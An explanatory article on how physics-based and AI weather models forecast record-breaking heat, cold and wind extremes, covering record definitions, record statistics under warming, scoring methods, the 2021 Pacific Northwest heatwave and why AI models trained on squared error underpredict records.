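# Record-breaking extremes as a test of weather forecast models: why they are hard to predict and how to score them

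## Records, forecasts and the data that judge them

A record-breaking weather extreme is a temperature, wind speed or other quantity that goes beyond every value previously recorded for the same place and time of year. Such events are a severe test of a weather forecast model because they lie outside the conditions used to build, tune or train it. Researchers disagree about whether physics-based or artificial intelligence (AI) models forecast them better. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found that a physics-based model, which computes the weather from the equations of the atmosphere, forecast heat, cold and wind records more accurately than leading AI models, which infer it from past weather. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (October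 2026) found that AI models forecast the record heat of 2022 better than a leading physics-based system when both issued a set of possible outcomes. Both findings can be correct, since the two studies scored different kinds of forecast in different ways.

### What counts as a record

Global weather data come on a grid, with one value of each quantity per cell at any one time. Zhang and colleagues used cells a quarter of a degree across, or about 28 kilometres from north to south. For a land cell in August, for example, they collected the air temperature at four fixed hours of every day during the baseline period, 1979 to 2017. With four values a day, those 39 Augusts of 31 days give 4,836 values, and the highest is the old record.

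Suppose the old August record for a cell is 40 °C. If the cell reaches 43 °C on an August day in 2020, that is a record-breaking event, or record for short, with a margin of 3 °C. In general, if r is the highest baseline value for that cell and month, a new value x is a heat record when x > r, and its margin is x − r. For cold records, r is the lowest baseline value, the condition is x < r, and the margin is r − x.

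These records differ slightly from those in newspaper headlines. Each month has its own threshold, so a mild January afternoon can set a heat record. The threshold also stays fixed after the baseline ends, so 40.5 °C in August 2020 would still count even if the same cell had reached 41 °C in August 2018. The baseline is meant to mark the limit of what the models have seen. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, the version of the study published in *Science Advances*, that the AI models are not retrained after the baseline ends, so a later record cannot help them predict the next one.

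Other studies define and measure records slightly differently. Wessel and colleagues compare each value only with baseline values from the same hour of the day, so an unusually warm night can be a record even though afternoons that month are always warmer. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), a second October study of AI forecasts, extends the baseline to 2021 and rescales the margin, since a 3 °C margin is more unusual where the weather is steady than where it is erratic. It takes the highest value of the month in each baseline year, divides the margin by the standard deviation of those maxima, and calls the result the record's depth. A margin of 3 °C has depth 2 where the standard deviation is 1.5 °C, and depth 1 where it is 3 °C.

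### How the two kinds of model make a forecast

A physics-based model, also called a numerical weather prediction model, starts from an estimate of wind, temperature, pressure and moisture everywhere on the globe at one moment. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose forecasts are the benchmark in nearly all of this research, makes this estimate by blending millions of observations with a short forecast from its own model. The short forecast fills in the places that no instrument covers. This process is called data assimilation, and the estimate it produces is called the analysis.

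From there the model solves equations for how wind, surface pressure, temperature and water vapour change with time, moves the whole atmosphere forward by one time step, and repeats. Clouds, turbulence and many other processes are too small for the grid to resolve, so the model uses approximate formulas for their average effect on each grid cell, as ECMWF's *Model Structure* explains.

The physics-based forecast in the 2025 study is HRES (high-resolution forecast), a single run of ECMWF's model out to ten days, with a grid spacing of about 9 kilometres and 137 vertical levels. ECMWF has since removed HRES as a separate product because it duplicated another run (ECMWF, 2026), and the *Medium Range Ensemble* page of its user guide now lists the name as obsolete. The studies still use the name because they score forecasts for 2018, 2020 and 2022.

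A forecast's lead time is the time between its issue and the moment it describes. A forecast that starts from the weather at noon on Monday and describes noon on Wednesday has a lead time of two days. Errors generally grow with lead time, so a comparison of models means little unless it gives the lead time.

An AI weather model is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on about four decades of archived weather. They give it the state of the atmosphere at some past moment, let it compute the state a few hours later, compare the result with the archived state for that time, and adjust the numbers to reduce the error. ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, computes the state six hours ahead from the present state and the state six hours earlier, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). For a longer forecast, it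 takes its own output as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

The three AI models in the 2025 study work on the same principle. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, who scored the same three, describe how they differ:

- GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, moves in steps of six hours.
- Pangu-Weather, from Huawei Cloud, chains separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours.
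- FuXi, from a team in Shanghai, uses one network for the first five days, a second for the next five and a third for days 10 to 15.

Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained on data from 1979 to 2017, so that period became the usual baseline. The version of GraphCast that made the 2020 forecasts was also trained on 2018 and 2019, so a few of the "records" in that test may not have exceeded the extremes in its training data.

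None of the three has physical laws such as the conservation of energy built in, but all still depend on a physics-based model for their starting state. When ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system in 2026, the analysis changed, and the temperature errors of the existing AIFS rose by up to 20% in tests that started from the new analysis. ECMWF then retrained AIFS partly on the new data.

### One number or many

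HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each give one number for each grid cell and time. This is a single-value forecast, also called a "deterministic" or "point" forecast. It doesn't include any measure of uncertainty, which varies a lot from day to day in a chaotic atmosphere, where tiny errors in the starting state grow into large ones.

An ensemble forecast estimates the chance of an event by running a model many times. ECMWF runs its model once from the best available starting state, which gives the control forecast, and 50 more times with slight changes to the starting state and the model. If 10 of the 50 altered runs pass 40 °C, the estimated chance of passing 40 °C is about 20%. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on ensembles, these probabilities are reliable if an event happens on 70% of the occasions when its forecast chance is 70%. AI models can produce ensembles too. Wessel and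 colleagues scored 56 forecasts per case from GenCast and 64 from WeatherNext 2, both Google models.

Two single-value forecasts can also differ in what they are forecasts *of*, and a good part of the dispute turns on this. Suppose that, on today's information, Thursday will bring 20 °C if a cold front arrives in time and 30 °C if it does not, and that the two are equally likely. Most single-value AI models train on squared error, so take a network that answers f every time this situation comes up. Its average squared error is

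½(f − 20)² + ½(f − 30)² = (f − 25)² + 25,

which is smallest at f = 25. Training therefore drives the network towards 25 °C, a temperature that Thursday will not have. This is the conditional mean, the average of all outcomes still possible given today's information.

A single physics-based run, such as HRES, instead follows one possible course of the weather. In this example it forecasts either 20 °C or 30 °C, so it is either exactly right or ten degrees wrong. Wessel and colleagues argue that comparing HRES with an AI model trained on squared error confuses the type of a forecast with its quality. They illustrate the difference with London at noon on 19 July 2022, when the city broke its temperature record. In forecasts made 84 hours ahead, HRES was warmer than the ensemble average, although both came from the same centre's physics-based system.

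### What stands in for the truth

Most grid cells have no thermometer, so researchers score forecasts against a dataset they treat as true, called the reference data. Three choices are common.

ERA5 is a reanalysis, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF used one fixed version of its model to run data assimilation over decades of old observations, which gives a complete and consistent history on a global grid. Most AI weather models were trained on ERA5, and nearly all the studies of records take their baseline from it. Its weakness is that the model version behind it is old. According to *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), a paper on an AI model for forecasts several weeks ahead, that version has a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres, while today's analysis comes from a much newer version at about 9 kilometres.

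HRES-fc0 is the starting state of each HRES forecast, at hour zero. It has a finer grid than ERA5 and uses more and newer observations. But ECMWF changed the model behind it about once or twice a year, and no comparable archive goes back to 1979. Van Velthoven and colleagues, like Wessel and colleagues, therefore take the old record from ERA5 even when they use HRES-fc0 for the new value. In that case, the test compares a value from one dataset with a record from another.

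Station readings come from thermometers and wind gauges. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations from the HadISD collection, compared each with its own past, and matched it to the forecast for the nearest land cell within 30 kilometres. A station measures one spot, while a grid value represents several hundred square kilometres, so the two can differ considerably on a mountainside or a coast. Station readings are also not fully independent of the gridded data, because ECMWF uses them to produce both ERA5 and HRES-fc0.

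Biegert and colleagues point out that ERA5 and ECMWF's analyses only approximate the real atmosphere. The errors matter fairly little for average weather but a great deal for records, since ERA5 and HRES-fc0 often disagree about whether a record was broken.

### Errors, averages and warnings

Most comparisons of weather models begin with the root mean square error, or RMSE. Subtract the reference value x from the forecast f in every case, square the differences, average them, and take the square root:

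RMSE = √( Σ w(f − x)² / Σ w ).

The weight w corrects for the shrinking of latitude–longitude grid cells towards the poles. Bias is the same average without the squaring or the root, Σ w(f − x) / Σ w, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Two forecasts that miss by +2 °C and −2 °C have a bias of zero and an RMSE of 2 °C. If both miss by −2 °C, the RMSE is still 2 °C but the bias is −2 °C, so bias can reveal a model that is always too cool.

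RMSE can favour one kind of forecast over another. In the Thursday example, the forecast of 25 °C is always wrong by five degrees, so its RMSE is 5 °C. A forecast that picks 20 °C or 30 °C at random is right half the time and wrong by ten degrees the other half, so its RMSE is √50, about 7.1 °C. Neither forecast is biased. The 25 °C forecast has the lower RMSE even though that temperature never occurs, which is why Biegert and colleagues call the measure arguably unfair to physics-based models.

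An average error over all cases shows almost nothing about how well a model predicts records. Zhang and colleagues examined 244,450 land cells at two times a day in 2020, or about 179 million cases. ERA5 shows heat records in 162,751 of them, roughly one in 1,100. Suppose a model has an RMSE of 1.5 °C on everything else and misses every heat record by 5 °C. Its overall RMSE would rise only to about 1.507 °C, too little for a modeller to notice from that score alone.

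Erich Fischer, a climate scientist at ETH Zurich and a co-author of the 2025 study, told the climate news site Carbon Brief that accurate forecasts are "most needed" in the run-up to possible records, because they trigger the early warnings that limit the damage (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Zhang and colleagues add that societies prepare for the extremes of recent decades, so losses tend to be especially large when an event goes well beyond those extremes. During the 2021 heatwave in the north-western United States and Canada, temperatures passed local records by up to 5 °C, so a forecast that stopped at the old record would have been as much as 5 °C too low.

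## How often records fall and how to build a test set of them

A test of how well models forecast records needs many records, and the tester should know roughly how many to expect. If the count is far from that number, either the climate has changed or the definition of a record is affecting the count in a way the tester did not intend.

### The chance of a record when the climate stays the same

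Take the highest August temperature at one place in each of n past years, then add this year's. If the climate is not changing and the years are independent of each other, each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the highest. The chance that this year breaks the record is therefore

P = 1/(n + 1).

Counting rankings gives the same result. Two earlier years and a new one can rank in six ways, and the new year comes first in two of them, so its chance of setting a record is one third. With n earlier years there are (n + 1)! rankings, and the new year comes first in n! of them, so the chance is 1/(n + 1). *On the Role of Global Warming on the Statistics of Record-Breaking Temperatures* gives the rule in this form. Other papers, such as *Record-breaking temperatures reveal a warming climate* (2010), give it as 1/n because their n includes the new year.

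The argument works for any distribution of temperatures, so the same rule applies in any month or climate, and to wind as well as heat. But the argument needs one value per year. Readings from the same heatwave are high together, so a new reading's chance of beating all 4,836 readings in the 39-year August baseline described earlier is not 1/4,837.

The first value in a series is always a record, the second has a 1/2 chance of being one, the third 1/3, and so on. The chance of a record is therefore 1/40, or 2.5%, in the year after a 39-year baseline, and 1% after a 99-year baseline. *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate* (Fischer, Bador and colleagues, 2025) gives the expected total as about 5.2 records in 100 years and fewer than ten in 10,000 years.

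### What warming does to the odds

In a warming climate the newest year has a head start over all the earlier ones. Suppose the yearly values rise by ν degrees a year and scatter around that trend with standard deviation σ. If the scatter follows a bell curve and the trend is small, Fischer and colleagues give the approximation

P ≈ 1/n + (ν/σ) × (2√π/e²) × √(ln(n²/8π)),

where n now includes the new year. Take a 41-year baseline, so n = 42, with warming of 0.02 °C a year and a scatter of 2 °C. The first term is 2.4% and the second adds 1.0%, so the chance of a heat record is about 3.4%. For cold records the trend works in the opposite direction, and the chance drops to about 1.4%. A trend of one hundredth of the scatter per year, far too small for anyone to notice from one summer to the next, makes heat records more than twice as likely as cold ones.

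Climate scientists express the observed change as a record ratio, the frequency of records divided by the frequency expected in an unchanging climate. For all-time daily heat records over land, Fischer and colleagues put the ratio at about 4.1 for 2016 to 2024. It was higher in 2023, at 5.5, and in 2024, at 6.2. For cold records the ratio was about 0.5 in ERA5 and 0.2 in the Berkeley Earth temperature dataset, so the size of the decline in cold records is less certain than the decline itself.

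The effect also appears in individual time series. In *How climate change is fuelling record-breaking extreme weather*, Fischer (2025) counts 14 records in 75 years for the hottest five-day period of the year in the Pacific north-west of North America. The 1/(n + 1) rule predicts about five.

The odds of a record depend on how fast the climate is warming, not directly on how warm it already is. If warming stopped, each new year would compete with a growing number of equally warm years, and its chance of a record would fall again. Fischer, Sippel and Knutti made this point about record-shattering events, which beat the old record by a wide margin, in *Increasing probability of record-shattering climate extremes* (2021). Their high-emission simulations show how the chance of a week-long hot spell that beats the old record by three standard deviations or more changes over time. Compared with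 the three decades before 2021, that chance is two to seven times as high for 2021–2050 and between three and 21 times as high for 2051–2080. Fischer and colleagues project a heat record ratio of about 15.7 at the end of the century under high emissions and about 1.8 under very low emissions. The low-emission ratio is well below today's, even though the world would be warmer than it is now.

A test set drawn from any recent year will therefore contain many heat records and few cold ones, so results for cold records are based on a smaller sample.

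### The rule against the records of 2020

Biegert and colleagues provide the numbers for a check. They took the old records from ERA5 for 1979 to 2019, which is 41 years, and looked for new ones in 2020 on a global grid of 29,040 points. Each point has 12 monthly heat records. If the climate were unchanging, each would have a chance of 1/42 of falling, and if the months were also independent, the chance that at least one fell would be

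1 − (41/42)¹² ≈ 25%.

In 2020, 33.7% of points had a monthly heat record and 7.3% had a monthly cold record. These shares correspond to a chance of about 3.4% per month for heat and about 0.6% for cold, compared with 2.4% in an unchanging climate.

The comparison is rough for several reasons. Months are not independent. A patch of tropical ocean that is unusually warm in March is often still warm in April, so records cluster at the same points and fewer points have at least one. This clustering does not change the average number of monthly records per point, which is 12/42, or about 0.29. The test also uses the weather only at midnight and noon Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The rule applies exactly only if the baseline uses those same hours, because a baseline with more hours has more chances to catch the daily peak. The forecasts in the test start no later than 16 December, so December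 is incomplete.

Biegert and colleagues' counts for other variables indicate how much this matters. Monthly wind records fell at 19.2% of points, records for high air pressure at 18.1% and records for low air pressure at 15.3%. Warming affects wind and pressure much less directly than temperature, so their shares should be close to 25% if the simple calculation is right. The lower figures suggest that the calculation overstates the expected share by several percentage points. If so, the excess of heat records in 2020 was larger than the gap between 25% and 33.7%.

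### Choices that change the count

A record set is the list of places and times that count as records in a test. Its size depends heavily on how a record is defined, as these counts from ERA5 show.

| Record set | Test year | Baseline and threshold | Grid cells | Heat records | Cold records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, main set | 2020 | 1979–2017, by calendar month, all hours together | 244,450 (land) | 162,751 | 32,991 |
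| Zhang and colleagues, alternative set | 2020 | 1979–2017, by 31-day window | 244,450 (land) | 90,471 | 18,054 |
| Biegert and colleagues | 2020 | 1979–2019, by calendar month | 29,040 (land and sea) | 28,490 | 3,500 |
| Wessel and colleagues | 2022 | 1979–2017, by calendar month and hour | 351,848 (land) | 622,799 | not studied |

The main set of Zhang and colleagues also contains 53,345 wind records. All of these counts are of cases, where a case is one grid cell at one time, so a long or large heatwave counts many times.

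**Baseline years.** A longer baseline makes records rarer. With ten years of data, each monthly record has a 9.1% chance of falling in the next year, and with 39 years it has a 2.5% chance. For an AI model, matching the baseline to the training years matters more than its length. The training data cover a certain range of temperatures for each cell and month, and the model has to extrapolate to predict values beyond it. If the baseline ends before the training data do, as for the GraphCast version mentioned earlier, some "records" may not be new to the model. If the baseline includes years outside the training data, the test set leaves out some values that would have been new to the model.

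Further training can easily break the match between the baseline years and a model's training years. Zhang and colleagues also scored an operational version of GraphCast, which its developers had trained further on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021. That period includes the test year, 2020, so the 2020 records were not new to this version. HRES has no training years in this sense, so for it the baseline only marks what is locally unprecedented.

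**Monthly or all-time records.** An all-time record beats every baseline value at that place, while a monthly record beats only those from the same calendar month. In an unchanging climate, a place has a 1/42 chance of an all-time heat record in the year after a 41-year baseline, but the expected number of monthly heat records is 12/42. Monthly records therefore give 12 times as many record months, spread over all seasons, which is a large gain when the forecasts to be scored cover only a year or two.

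The drawback is that many monthly records are harmless, like the mild January afternoon mentioned earlier. They are also a less severe test of the model. If an afternoon of 16 °C sets a January record in some town, the model's training data still includes many April days there at 16 °C, and only its occurrence in January is new. All-time records avoid this second problem, but some of them are harmless too. Fischer and colleagues mention a record rainfall at a gauge in northern Italy in 2021 that had little impact on society. Measuring performance on dangerous weather therefore requires some information about impacts as well as a record threshold.

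Calendar months also have arbitrary boundaries. Zhang and colleagues tried giving each day its own threshold, based on the 31-day window centred on that day in every baseline year. That cut the number of heat records by 44% and of cold records by 45%, and about 70% of the remaining events also broke the monthly record. The change of seasons probably explains the drop. In the northern September, the warmest days usually come at the start of the month. Under the monthly definition, 1 September is compared only with other September days, most of them later and cooler. Under the 31-day definition, it must also be warmer than the second half of August to set a heat record.

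Zhang and colleagues use a single monthly threshold for all four daily readings, rather than one for each reading time, but their main test looks for new records only at 00 and 12 UTC. A heat record is therefore likely only where one of those times falls near the warmest part of the local day. At 12 UTC it is early afternoon in much of Europe and Africa, but morning in South America and evening in Southeast Asia. Their main set has few or no records in South America, Southeast Asia or Australia, though more appeared there when they tested at 06 and 18 UTC. A "global" average over the main set is thus mostly an average over regions where 00 or 12 UTC is near the warmest time of day.

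Wessel and colleagues avoid this by using hourly thresholds. At midnight UTC it is night over 63.5% of the world's land, so their set includes many warm nights. Their count for 2022 is nearly four times the 162,751 of Zhang and colleagues, but the two counts also cover different years and numbers of cells, so the hourly threshold explains only part of the gap.

**Frozen or updated records.** Suppose the old record is 40 °C and a heatwave brings 41, 43, 42 and 41.5 °C on four successive days. All four days count if the record stays frozen at 40 °C, but only the first two count if it is updated after each new high, because 43 °C then becomes the threshold. Climate scientists who want to know how often records fall use updated records. A frozen record suits a test of AI models because their developers do not retrain them after the baseline ends.

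Freezing the record also lets warm places break it repeatedly. In Biegert and colleagues' 2020 data, readings at some points passed the monthly heat record more than 70 times. Points with at least one heat record had about three on average, while those with at least one cold record had fewer than two. To limit this repetition, Zhang and colleagues ran one version of their test that kept only the largest exceedance per month in each cell.

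A frozen heat record also becomes easier to beat as the climate warms. In an unchanging climate, the chance of beating a record from a 39-year baseline stays at 1/40 per year, however long ago the baseline ended. Warming raises this chance for heat records each year, so a test on 2022 will usually contain more of them than a test on 2018 with the same baseline. El Niño and La Niña, the natural warm and cool phases of the tropical Pacific, also strongly affect where temperature records fall, so Zhang and colleagues checked their results on both 2018 and 2020, which had different Pacific conditions.

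**Grid spacing.** The quarter-degree grid has about 36 times as many points as the 1.5-degree grid of Biegert and colleagues, so a heatwave of the same size produces about 36 times as many records on it. The extra records add little information because neighbouring cells share the same weather. A finer grid can also resolve local peaks, such as strong winds on a ridge, that a coarse grid smooths away. HRES-fc0, which comes from a finer model than ERA5, contains 338,235 wind records for 2020, compared with 53,345 in ERA5. Zhang and colleagues give its higher resolution as a possible reason.

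A test set that includes the sea will have more heat records per reading than one limited to land, though most of them will be far from any town. Air temperature varies less over the ocean, so the same warming trend breaks more records there. Fischer and colleagues put the heat record ratio for 2016 to 2024 at about 5.5 over the ocean and 4.1 over land. Land-only sets can also differ. Zhang and colleagues left out everything south of 60°S because some AI models behaved strangely there, an exclusion that can only help those models in the comparison. Wessel and colleagues used the same definition of land but describe no such exclusion, which would account for their extra 107,000 cells.

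The definition x > r includes a value that beats the old record by only a hundredth of a degree. Such a value is barely outside the training range, and a small error in the reference data could change whether it counts as a record. A tester can instead require x > r + c, where c is a minimum margin. Fischer and colleagues typically set c at one standard deviation of the annual maxima and call events that beat the old record by more than that "record-shattering".

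How much a minimum margin shrinks the test set depends on the tail of the distribution. If the margins follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 °C, then 37% of the records pass the old one by at least 1 °C, 14% by at least 2 °C and 5% by at least 3 °C. Daily rainfall has a heavier tail, so large margins are more common, and margins tend to grow over time even in an unchanging climate. Zhang and colleagues compute the errors for all records, then again for those above increasing values of c. This shows whether a model gets worse the further the weather goes beyond the old record.

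## Why forecast models miss records

Physics-based models, statistical models of extremes and AI weather models can all underestimate a record, but they fail at different steps. The late June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada is a good case for comparing them because researchers have studied it with all three. On 29 June, the village of Lytton, British Columbia, reached 49.6 °C, which was 4.6 °C above the previous Canadian record.

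### Physics-based models

To forecast that heat, a physics-based model had to simulate a chain of weather events correctly. *The unprecedented Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021* (White, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes how storms over the North Pacific lifted warm, moist air. As the water vapour condensed, it released heat, which helped to build a ridge of high pressure that stalled over the region. Under the ridge, air sank, compressed and warmed further, while the sky stayed clear close to the longest day of the year. White and colleagues traced the surface air back over four days in a US forecast model and found that it had gained about 14 °C from condensation, sunshine and mixing over the hot land, and about 4 °C from sinking.

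Two weeks before the peak, most of those storms had not formed. A model had to produce them from an imperfect estimate of the atmosphere over the whole Pacific, and small errors in that estimate grow. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers simulated the heatwave 500 times, changing only some numerical noise in the starting state. In the hottest runs, the five-day average of the daily maximum temperature was up to 2.9 °C higher than in the unchanged run.

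Several teams have checked how early forecasts showed the 2021 western North American heatwave. *The 2021 Western North American Heatwave and its Subseasonal Predictions* (Lin, Mo and Vitart, 2022) compared ten models that forecast several weeks ahead. *Predicting the unprecedented* (Emerton, Brimicombe and colleagues, 2022) evaluated ECMWF's forecasts, and White and colleagues followed those of a 42-run North American ensemble. *Heatwave attribution based on reliable operational weather forecasts* (Leach, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) used the ECMWF system to estimate the effect of climate change on the heatwave.

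| Forecast start | Days before 29 June | What the forecasts showed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | 19 | Most of the ten models had above-normal warmth in western Canada | Lin and colleagues |
| 14 June | 15 | Some ECMWF runs passed every value in the model's own climate | Emerton and colleagues |
| Before 17 June | More than 12 | No run of any of the ten models reached the observed anomaly | Lin and colleagues |
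| 18 June | 11 | The observed heat was just inside the range of the ECMWF ensemble | Leach and colleagues |
| 21 June | 8 | The North American ensemble had several days above the 95th percentile, with high confidence | White and colleagues |
| 23 June | 6 | All 50 altered ECMWF runs, and HRES, passed every value in the model's own climate | Emerton and colleagues |

The "model's own climate" is a set of 1,200 forecasts that ECMWF made for past years with the same model. The highest value in that set for the area around Lytton was 39.3 °C, according to ECMWF's page on the event. Every run six days ahead went well above that, so a physics-based model can forecast values well beyond any in its own climate. The turning point came around 21 June, when a significant fraction of the ensemble first brought the atmospheric river, a long band of very moist air, far enough inland, according to Leach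 and colleagues.

The forecasts were still too cool. Seven and five days ahead, HRES put the centre of the high pressure too far south-east, so it missed the worst heat further north. In the three grid cells that *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) examined, HRES made its largest long-range errors at the heatwave's peak on 27–29 June. One to three days ahead, HRES placed the high much more accurately, but Emerton and colleagues found its temperatures were still 2–5 °C below ERA5 across large areas. The North American forecasts issued as the heatwave began were often 1–3 °C below the observed highs, even after a statistical correction. Starting errors had little time to grow in these short-range forecasts, so much of the remaining shortfall probably came from the model itself.

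One possible cause is coarse grid spacing. In 2021 HRES had a spacing of 9 km and the ensemble 18 km, so four HRES cells fit inside one ensemble cell. If those four cells would reach 38, 40, 41 and 45 °C, the ensemble cell can show only their average, 41 °C. Consistent with this, Emerton and colleagues found that HRES came slightly closer to the highest temperatures than the ensemble did. But a 9 km cell is still too large to represent the steep, rocky canyon around Lytton, whose walls slow cooling at night. Halving the spacing requires four times as many cells and about twice as many time steps, so computing power limits how fine the grid can be.

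For the heatwave as a whole, though, grid spacing seems to have mattered little. In *How Do Climate Model Resolution and Atmospheric Moisture Affect the Simulation*, Liu, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) ran 20 forecasts from each of two start dates, 20 and 24 June, at spacings of about one degree and a quarter of a degree. Both versions predicted the heat and the ridge reasonably well a week ahead, as a ridge spans many cells on either grid. Grid spacing matters more for wind, because its peaks are often narrow.

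Liu and colleagues found a larger effect from moisture. Sunshine mostly evaporates water from wet soil but mostly heats the air over dry soil, and the model has to approximate the split. Liu's team cut or raised the humidity of the starting air, the evaporation rate, or both by 20%, about the size of their model's usual humidity error. The drier runs were substantially hotter. In a separate long simulation with a fine grid, the soil was much too dry and the region was on average 2.8 °C too warm. It is less clear how much dry soil contributed to the real event. White and colleagues think it likely played a role, while Leach and colleagues cite evidence that it was only a minor driver.

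Nights are also difficult to forecast. On a clear, calm night the ground cools faster than the air above it, and a shallow layer of cold air forms in which turbulence is weak and patchy. Models' turbulence formulas handle this layer badly, which Wessel and colleagues give as a likely reason why ECMWF's ensemble does worse at lead times that fall at night over most of the world's land. This weakness will therefore affect a test that counts warm nights as heat records more than one limited to afternoons.

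These formulas contain numbers that physics alone does not determine, such as how readily a leaf gives up water. Developers tune them so that forecasts fit a large body of past weather, nearly all of it ordinary. A tuned number that works at 30 °C may not work at 49 °C, even though the equations of motion hold at both temperatures. Statistical corrections that forecasters apply afterwards have the same problem. Suppose a model is 1 °C too cool on normal days and 4 °C too cool on record days. A correction fitted to two ordinary years will add about 1 °C and leave the record forecast about 3 °C too low.

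An ensemble can allow for such errors only if its runs differ enough. Suppose the ensemble is centred on 37 °C, the old record is 40 °C, and the real uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The true chance of a record is then 6.7%. If the runs have a standard deviation of only 1.4 °C, the ensemble puts the chance at 1.6%, and the chance that all 50 runs stay below the record rises from 3% to 45%. Wessel and colleagues report that ECMWF's ensemble had too little spread for surface temperature in 2022, mainly on the warm side. Errors that all the runs share, such as soil that is too wet, are especially hard to cover by varying the runs.

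### Extreme-value statistics

Statisticians estimate how hot a place can get without simulating the weather at all. They take the hottest day of each past summer and fit a distribution to those yearly maxima. Theory suggests a particular family, the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, because under broad conditions the largest of many values tends towards it. The probability that a year's maximum is at most y is

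F(y) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) },

for all y that make the square bracket positive. The location μ sets where typical maxima lie, and the scale σ sets how much they vary. The shape ξ controls the upper tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is long and has no end. If ξ is negative, which is common for temperature, the bracket shrinks to zero at a finite temperature, and the distribution stops there. The bound is

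b = μ − σ/ξ.

If summer maximum temperatures follow a generalized extreme value distribution with a location of 34 °C, a scale of 2 °C and a shape of −0.25, their upper bound is 34 + 2/0.25 = 42 °C. The chance that a summer's maximum exceeds 38 °C is 6%. For 40 °C it is 0.4%, or about one summer in 256, and for 41 °C it is about one in 4,100. At 42 °C and above, the probability is zero.

The bound is very sensitive to the shape parameter. With the same location and scale, the bound is 44 °C for a shape of −0.20 and about 47 °C for a shape of −0.15. Seventy summers of data can easily leave the shape uncertain by more than this difference of 0.05. So a bound from one station's record is a rough estimate, even though it can look like a physical limit.

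*Explaining the unexplainable* (Zhang, Risser and colleagues, 2023) fitted generalized extreme value (GEV) distributions to summer maximum temperatures from 1950–2020 at 438 weather stations in the US Pacific Northwest. The location parameter could shift with greenhouse gas levels, so the upper bound could rise as the climate warmed. Even so, when each station was fitted separately, the 2021 heat exceeded the estimated bound at more than 38% of them. Two earlier studies had found the same problem. Where the heat exceeded the bound, the fitted model gives the event zero probability, so it can't be used to estimate how much climate change raised the odds.

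The simplest of the three main replies is to add 2021 to the data and fit again. Philip and Kew did this in a rapid study they led in 2021 and concluded that the heatwave would have been "virtually impossible" without human-caused warming. But Zhang, Risser and colleagues report that in another study, adding 2021 made the GEV distribution fit the data poorly at many stations. This suggests that the 2021 value did not come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, or at least that a GEV model this simple does not describe both.

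Zhang, Risser and colleagues instead pooled information across stations. A past heatwave that hit a town 100 km away could have hit this one, so modelling each station alone leaves out evidence about what is possible. They first added drought, the El Niño cycle and urban growth as explanatory factors, which cut the share of stations above the bound from 38% to 28%. Requiring the fitted parameters to vary smoothly over the map then cut it to 10.3%, and allowing for the fact that one heatwave affects many stations at once cut it to 3.4%.

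This is an improvement, since the fit used no data from 2021, but it is not a successful prediction. At many coastal stations the new bound is finite but very high, so the model only shows that the event was possible, where it had previously been ruled out. The team also designed the model with the 2021 failure in mind. According to White and colleagues, estimates of how often such a heatwave should occur in today's climate still range from once in 200 years to once in 100,000 years.

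Another approach is to use a model that simulates the weather. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) notes that statistical approaches cannot account for the large-scale weather that drives the most extreme events. To account for it, Leach and colleagues started from ECMWF's forecasts, which had predicted the heatwave, and ran them again with pre-industrial carbon dioxide levels and a cooler ocean. They concluded that human influence had made the heatwave at least eight times more likely, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 50.

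A GEV fit gives a long-run probability, not a forecast for any given day. In the example above, the chance of passing 40 °C is 0.4% per summer whether the date is 1 June or 28 June, whatever the weather maps show. On 23 June 2021 every ECMWF run pointed to unprecedented heat around Lytton, while a station's GEV fit would have given the same probability as in any other week of that summer. A long-run probability is still useful as a baseline that a real forecast should beat. Simple historical frequencies cannot serve as that baseline for records because, as Van Velthoven and colleagues note, they give every new record a probability of zero. A GEV fit at least gives some probability to values between the old record and its upper bound.

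### AI weather models: averaging

Two explanations compete for why single-value AI models forecast records too weakly. One is that training on squared error teaches them to output the conditional mean, as in the Thursday example earlier. This holds for any number of possible outcomes. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes single-value AI models as producing something close to the "average" forecast. Training on absolute error instead teaches a model to output the median, which also leaves out the tails.

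Averaging over possible outcomes smooths a forecast map. If a narrow ridge of heat is equally likely to arrive over the second or the fourth of five neighbouring cells, the two possible maps might be 30, 40, 30, 30, 30 °C and 30, 30, 30, 40, 30 °C. The best forecast under squared error is their average, 30, 35, 30, 35, 30 °C. It has no cell above 35 °C, although one cell will certainly reach 40 °C. Early forecasts of the 2021 heatwave had position errors, so this kind of uncertainty occurs in practice. It grows with lead time, so the smoothing should increase with it.

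Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the record margin, and took this as a sign of trouble with extrapolation. Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that a perfect forecast of the mean would show the same pattern. Suppose temperatures at a place average 25 °C, everything follows a bell curve, and the forecast explains 90% of the variance. Among days that turn out to reach x, the forecast is on average too low by

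(1 − 0.9) × (x − 25).

Forecasts are on average 1.6 °C too low for days that reach 41 °C and 2 °C too low for days that reach 45 °C, because the hottest days are disproportionately those on which the unpredictable part of the temperature was also high.

### AI weather models: a range limit

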